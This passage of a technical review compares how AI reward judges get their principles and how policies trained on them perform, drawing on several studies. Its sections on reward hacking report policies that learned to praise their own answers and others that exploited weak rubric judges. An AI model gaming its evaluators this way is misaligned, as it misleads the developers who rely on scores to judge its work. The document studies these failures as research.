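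The method probably misses factual correctness, which matters for judges. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. In the earlier invented case, where the more factual response was usually the longer one, the method could find length but probably not factuality. ICAI's proposing model can at least suggest "select the more accurate response", whether or not it can check the facts.

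Once a harmful preference has been described, developers can correct the labels that reflect it. Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples in which votes against refusals had rewarded harmful answers. They report a 37% gain in safety on RewardBench 2 and no loss in general performance. They used the extracted principle to correct the data from which a judge would infer its own criteria, rather than adding it to a judge's prompt.

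### Extracted rubrics on other datasets

Most of these tests use new pairs from the dataset that supplied the principles. A list that reconstructs 65% of held-out PRISM labels might not help on anything else, and the conflicts between datasets are a reason to doubt that it would.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* tests extraction on other data, for judges that compare generated or edited images. The method extracts rubrics from about 100 preference pairs in ShareGPT-4o-Image, a collection of GPT-4o images. Its check-and-refine step discards fewer than 4% of the candidates. A language model then merges the rest into one structured rubric for each task, with criteria that run from overall fit to fine detail. The judge, which gets no training, receives this same rubric for every pair in the task, although the paper often calls its rubrics prompt-specific.

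| Judge, without → with the rubric | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2, generation | MM-RewardBench2, editing | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 → 70.2 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 59.2 → 65.5 | 54.0 → 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 70.5 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 57.5 → 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 → 78.3 | 75.1 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 79.2 | 61.2 → 63.3 |

The rubric raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, measured against human labels from datasets that were not used to write it. The untrained judge in Zhou and colleagues' hint test also became more accurate. Neither result shows how an extracted rubric would affect a judge already trained with reinforcement learning to write its own criteria.

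It's less clear how much the 100 pairs contributed. A general rubric that a language model wrote without seeing any labels might have raised accuracy as much by making the judge look at several aspects of each image. The experiment with different rubric writers doesn't settle this. In that experiment, Gemini scored 75.9% on HPDv3 with no rubric, 77.5% with one from Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with one from GPT-5, and 79.2% with its own. The paper describes the weakest writer's rubric as closing more than half the gap between no rubric and Gemini's own. By these figures, it closed 1.6 of the 3.3 points, slightly less than half. Gemini's own rubric raised accuracy by 3.3 points here but by 1.7 in the main experiment, so the benefit varies more between experiments than the reported error margins (0.1 to 0.4 points) suggest.

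A third variant adds examples from each benchmark's own training data, along with people's reasons for their preferences, to the prompt that generates the rubric. Gemini's accuracy on HPDv3 then rose to 90.8%, and the gap between its accuracy in the two presentation orders shrank from 30.2 points to 8.9, compared with 27.8 under the ordinary rubric. Information about the target data can therefore improve results substantially, but this variant no longer tests performance on unfamiliar data. The result also needs replication because it is far above the 76.9% reached by HPSv3, a trained reward model that does much better on this benchmark than on others.

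The same paper contains a loose comparison between a judge given an extracted rubric and one trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B with the extracted rubric scored 70.2% on HPDv3 and 62.7% on the generation part of MM-RewardBench2. UnifiedReward-Thinking, the judge trained to reason, scored 68.1% and 66.0%. Each scored higher on one benchmark, and the two judges differ in too many other ways for the scores to show which approach is better.

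For text, *Auto-Rubric* (2025) builds its rubrics from as few as 70 labelled examples and claims to match or exceed fully trained reward models. *AutoRule* (2025) has a reasoning model explain why one response is preferable, then extracts explicit rules from that reasoning in a second pass and merges duplicates in a third. These rules have the same weakness as ICAI's proposals, because a model that has been told which response won can justify almost any choice.

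*C2* (2026) trains a judge to handle bad rubrics. Starting from plain preference labels, it pairs each training example with one helpful rubric and one misleading one. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained this way averaged 78.5% over four general benchmarks, the same as in a setting that used rubrics from a model four times its size. Without this training, a reasoning judge became less accurate when given self-generated rubrics. Zhou and colleagues' verdict-trained judge had a similar loss in the hint test, which training with supplied texts might have prevented.

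## What happens to policies trained on the two kinds of reward

A reward model can be accurate on stored preference pairs and still train a policy badly. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy drifts toward whatever the reward model overrates, even if the stored pairs, which don't change during training, hardly ever contained it.

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of ordinary pairs but always prefers a response that praises itself. If one stored pair in 500 contains self-praise, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most 0.16 points, which is far too little to detect with a test set. Now suppose a policy writes five responses to each prompt, and 1% of its responses contain self-praise. About 5% of the groups include at least one such response. A self-praising response wins each of these groups, so training makes self-praise more likely. Eventually self-praise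 is common, and the judge's 80% accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how it performs on the responses it now scores.

### More accurate judges that trained weaker policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured this gap for creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model, called Gold, to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. Gold agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used Gold to relabel about 21,800 other pairs and trained smaller judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Some of these judges answered immediately and learned by supervised fine-tuning. Others reasoned first and learned from a verdict reward through GRPO.

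Each judge then trained a policy by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. Gold rated the policies but was not used to train them. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins.

The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately peaked higher. Its average lead at the peak was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. More training could also make a judge less useful. Training with a reasoning judge at 79.2% accuracy produced a stronger policy than training with a later version of the same judge at 82.3%.

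In one run, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while Gold's rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Gold's rating also fluctuated (it was 577 at step 450), so the exact size of the fall means little.

Gold is a learned model that answers immediately, and it may have similar biases to the judges that also answer immediately. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained with those judges won only 42 of the comparisons. The experiment changed the training method along with the reasoning, and it did not vary the source of the principles. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the 3-to-5-point accuracy gaps between Zhou's judges predict policy quality.

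### Grouped comparison

Zhou and colleagues faced a practical problem before they could train a policy. Their judge scores two responses at a time, but GRPO needs one reward for each response in a group. Their solution, grouped comparison, compares every response with every other and averages the scores it receives. For k responses, the reward of response y_i is

S(y_i) = [1 / (2(k − 1))] · Σ_{j≠i} [s(y_i | y_i, y_j) + s(y_i | y_j, y_i)]

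where s(y_i | y_i, y_j) is the score y_i gets when the judge sees it first, and s(y_i | y_j, y_i) is its score when the judge sees it second.

With three responses there are six judgments. These scores are invented:

| Shown first | Shown second | First response's score | Second response's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 8 | 6 |
| B | A | 7 | 7 |
| A | C | 9 | 4 |
| C | A | 5 | 8 |
| B | C | 8 | 5 |
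| C | B | 6 | 7 |

A's reward is (8 + 7 + 9 + 8) / 4 = 8. The same calculation gives B a reward of 7 and C a reward of 5. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34.

This judge always adds a point to the response it sees first, and averaging both orders cancels that bonus. However, the code in the paper's appendix submits each pair only once, with the earlier response first. In the example, only the judgments of A–B, A–C and B–C would remain, and the rewards would be 8.5, 7 and 4.5. A gains half a point for being first in the batch, and C loses half a point for being last. Since the order within a batch is arbitrary, this adds noise to training but doesn't favour any kind of response. It could still decide the ranking of two almost equally good responses.

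Zhou and colleagues used five responses per prompt, which means 10 judgments if each pair is compared once, or 20 if each pair is compared in both orders. They report that, within a certain range, policies improved almost linearly with the number of responses, but only when they used both grouped comparison and a verdict-trained judge.

Grouped comparison makes the ranking within a group more reliable, but it can't detect a fault that the whole group shares. If all five responses have become too long, one of them still gets the highest reward.

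### Policies trained with and without supplied principles

Zhou and colleagues trained one policy with the judge that received principles and another with the judge that inferred them. The second policy's scores are identical to those of Qwen2-VL-7B in the paper's main results, so that was evidently the policy model, and its scores before training are known.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supplied principles | Inferred principles | Lead of inferred |
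|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench | 52.58 | 60.76 | 62.31 | 1.55 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 81.30 | 99.57 | 103.55 | 3.98 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 61.80 | 63.75 | 71.98 | 8.23 |
| MM-Vet | 60.32 | 62.57 | 63.92 | 1.35 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | 52.98 | 55.35 | 59.11 | 3.76 |

MIA-Bench tests whether a model follows complicated instructions about an image. The two LLaVA benchmarks have an AI judge compare the model's answer with a reference answer, and a score above 100 means the judge rated the model's higher. The two MM-Vet benchmarks test combinations of skills such as recognising objects, reading text in an image and doing mathematics.

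Both judges improved the policy on every benchmark. The average gain was 10.4 points with inferred principles and 6.6 with supplied ones, a little over a third less. The same policy gained 3.5 points on average from the untrained judge and lost 1.0 when it learned from a score-only model through GRPO, so the verdict-trained judge improved the policy more than either, even with supplied principles.

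The advantage of inferred principles varies by benchmark. LLaVA-Wilder accounts for 44% of the total advantage, while the leads on MIA-Bench and MM-Vet are about 1.5 points each. The paper gives no error bars or repeated runs here either, and the uncertainty about which list the judge received affects these results as well as the accuracies.

The comparison also omits two safety benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and MSS-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues use in their main experiment. They don't explain why. The omission matters because the judge with supplied principles lost 5 points of accuracy on safety pairs. If those principles concerned only helpfulness, safety is also where the policy trained with that judge would be most likely to do worse.

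### What the 18.1% improvement measures

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained four policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested each on all seven benchmarks. They report an average improvement of 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary RLHF. They don't say how they calculated this average, and the plain mean of the 28 gains in their results is 14.7 points. The table gives plain means, calculated from the published scores, for each reward used with GRPO.

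| Reward | Mean gain, seven benchmarks | Mean gain without MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only model | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Untrained judge | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Supervised judge | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Verdict-trained judge, inferred principles | 14.7 | 10.3 |

Almost all of the score-only model's gain comes from MM-SafetyBench, where every reward produced large improvements. The verdict-trained judge has a much clearer advantage on the other six benchmarks. It produced the best result in 25 of the 28 combinations of policy and benchmark, in a comparison that included score-only models used through PPO and DPO.

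This is fairly strong evidence for the whole method. But like the 20.4% accuracy gain, it doesn't isolate the effect of where the principles come from. Grouped comparison is another difference between the score-only model and the judges. Only the five-benchmark comparison above varies whether the judge received principles.

Testing the supervised judge also didn't predict how good the resulting policies would be. Its scores matched human ratings less closely than the untrained judge's did, but the policies trained with it were better on average.

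### Policies that learned to praise themselves

Zhou and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing what its developers want. They trained both the judge and the policy for five passes through the data instead of two. The policy began to end its answers with long passages about their merits.

GPT-4o, the outside judge on some of the benchmarks, tended to repeat this praise in its assessments. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the praise by hand and evaluated the answers again, the over-trained policy did worse than the normally trained one.

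| Benchmark | Before training | Normal training | Over-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench | 52.58 | 62.31 | 58.72 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 81.30 | 103.55 | 113.34 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 61.80 | 71.98 | 73.68 |
| MM-Vet | 60.32 | 63.92 | 58.52 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | 52.98 | 59.11 | 50.87 |

Over-training raised scores on the two benchmarks that compare an answer with a reference and lowered them on the other three. On both versions of MM-Vet, the policy scored lower than it had before any training.

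The mean gain over the five benchmarks hides most of this. It is 10.4 points for the normal policy, 9.2 for the over-trained policy and 6.6 for the policy trained with supplied principles. The over-trained policy is a worse choice than the one trained with supplied principles, despite its higher mean, because it advertises its own answers and has become worse at reading images.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that over-training damaged the judge's ability to read text in images, so it relied on the responses' claims instead of checking them. The simpler mechanism in the example at the start of this section could produce the same behaviour even in a judge that reads images well.

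Zhou and colleagues argue that hacking doesn't explain their main results, because the normally trained policy improved on all five benchmarks and the answers they examined contained no self-praise. This rules out overt self-praise fairly well. A policy could still learn a milder form of hacking, such as a confident tone or a claim to cover every aspect of the question, and AI judges might reward that too. On their project page, they acknowledge that self-praise inflates scores on benchmarks whose scoring resembles their judge's.

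This weakens the evidence for inferred principles in particular. Their average lead is 6.1 points on the two LLaVA benchmarks, where self-praise raises scores, and 2.2 points on the other three. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of the benefit. Blind human ratings of both policies' answers could settle the matter, but the paper reports no human ratings of its policies.

### Would supplied principles have prevented it?

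Zhou and colleagues over-trained only the judge that inferred its principles, and no later study in this section repeats the experiment with a list of principles in the prompt. Whether supplied principles would have prevented self-praise is therefore untested.

A general list of principles probably wouldn't have been enough. If the judge scores clarity and informativeness, the policy can write that its answer is clear and informative. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a policy trained on supplied rubrics began to praise its own answers. It added sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which the grader often accepted. A specific rule, such as "give no credit for claims a response makes about its own quality", has a better chance of working, but only if someone anticipates the trick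 and the judge applies the rule.

Judges that check supplied criteria can be exploited in other ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. They used a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

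With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. A common error was to give full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires a drug's dose and a warning about its side effects, the judge might accept the dose alone.

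A stronger judge reduced these errors but didn't solve the problem of incomplete lists of criteria. Models that graded with the criteria preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge, but models that judged overall quality without them still preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including certain content, so adding more of it tended to raise the policy's reward.

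*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another weakness of the usual weighted sum, which is that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. If the critical criterion has a weight of 5 and five easy ones have a weight of 2 each, an answer that fails the critical one but meets all the easy ones still gets 10 of 15 points.

Rezaei and colleagues derive a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the written list contains only some. The difference between the policy update under the true reward and the update under the list is then at most

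√(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

The first factor measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. The second is the total weight of the missing criteria, and halving that weight halves the bound. But a criterion can look unimportant until the policy starts to violate it, as with self-praise.

Their remedy combines supplied and inferred principles. During training, a model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an older version and writes new criteria for the differences, which are added to the human-written list. In one of their examples, the list for a chemistry question rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. The original list gives both full marks, while a criterion written after comparing them could distinguish them. This method improved results by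 up to 8% over fixed lists. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for weaknesses before training by simulating how a policy would exploit a list, then repairs the list.

A direct test would over-train three policies, each against a different judge. One judge would infer its principles, one would use a general list, and one would use a list that also forbids credit for self-praise. Researchers could borrow the measurement from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two scores would show when each policy began to exploit its judge. The stronger judge might also reward self-praise, so people would need to rate some of the answers.

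### Human annotations in the judge's prompt

The closest later comparison of learned and supplied guidance is *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which studies privacy in AI agents that write messages using information from email, calendars and other tools. In one scenario, an agent has to request a $12,500 grant for a health fair. The funder needs only the fair's budget from the bank records, which also contain the organisation's account balances. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included the current account balance in the email.

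The dataset has 1,350 such scenarios, each with two responses. A total of 599 people marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something useful, chose the better one, and explained why. Tamber and colleagues turned these annotations into two rewards:

- An untrained judge reads the annotations for the scenario in its prompt, along with the two responses they describe, and then compares new responses to that scenario.
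- A trained judge has learned from the annotations across all training scenarios, through reinforcement learning, and compares new responses without seeing any annotations.

Both rewards use a form of grouped comparison with four responses per prompt and both presentation orders. The researchers trained three small policies with each reward. They call a response clean if it neither leaks nor omits. The table gives averages over the three policies on 200 test scenarios, using an ordinary prompt.

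| Reward | Leaks | Omissions | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.6% | 48.0% | 17.1% |
| Trained judge, no annotations in the prompt | 36.6% | 60.6% | 23.4% |
| Untrained judge with annotations in the prompt | 36.9% | 50.6% | 29.3% |

For all three policies, the reward with annotations in the prompt led to more clean responses than the trained judge's reward. The two rewards reduced leaks by almost the same amount on average, and the whole advantage came from fewer omissions. Tamber and colleagues had left omissions out of the trained judge's targets because annotators marked them too rarely, and that judge never saw the written explanations either. A policy trained on its scores could avoid leaks by saying less, and evidently did. The result therefore shows the value of richer information at least as much as that of putting it in the prompt.

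Another of the study's findings better isolates the effect of the annotations. When the same untrained judge scored responses without them, training made the policy worse. Adding them to the judge's prompt turned a useless reward into the best one in the study. Outside principles also helped an untrained judge in Zhou's hint test.

The trained judges chose the human-preferred response on 77–83% of the test pairs, while the untrained judges without annotations did so on 43–52%. However, the policies trained with the trained judge's reward omitted more, so accuracy on the stored pairs was again not a reliable way to pick the best reward.

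These annotations concern two specific answers to one prompt, unlike a general list of principles, so an annotator can note, for instance, that this funder doesn't need the account balance. Training requires at least two human annotations per prompt, although the finished policy needs none. The models that counted leaks and omissions in the test also read human annotations, which may have favoured the reward that used them too. Tamber and colleagues don't report results for a judge that was both trained on the annotations and given them in its prompt, so their study doesn't show whether training would make a judge worse at using them, as it seems to have done in Zhou's hint test.
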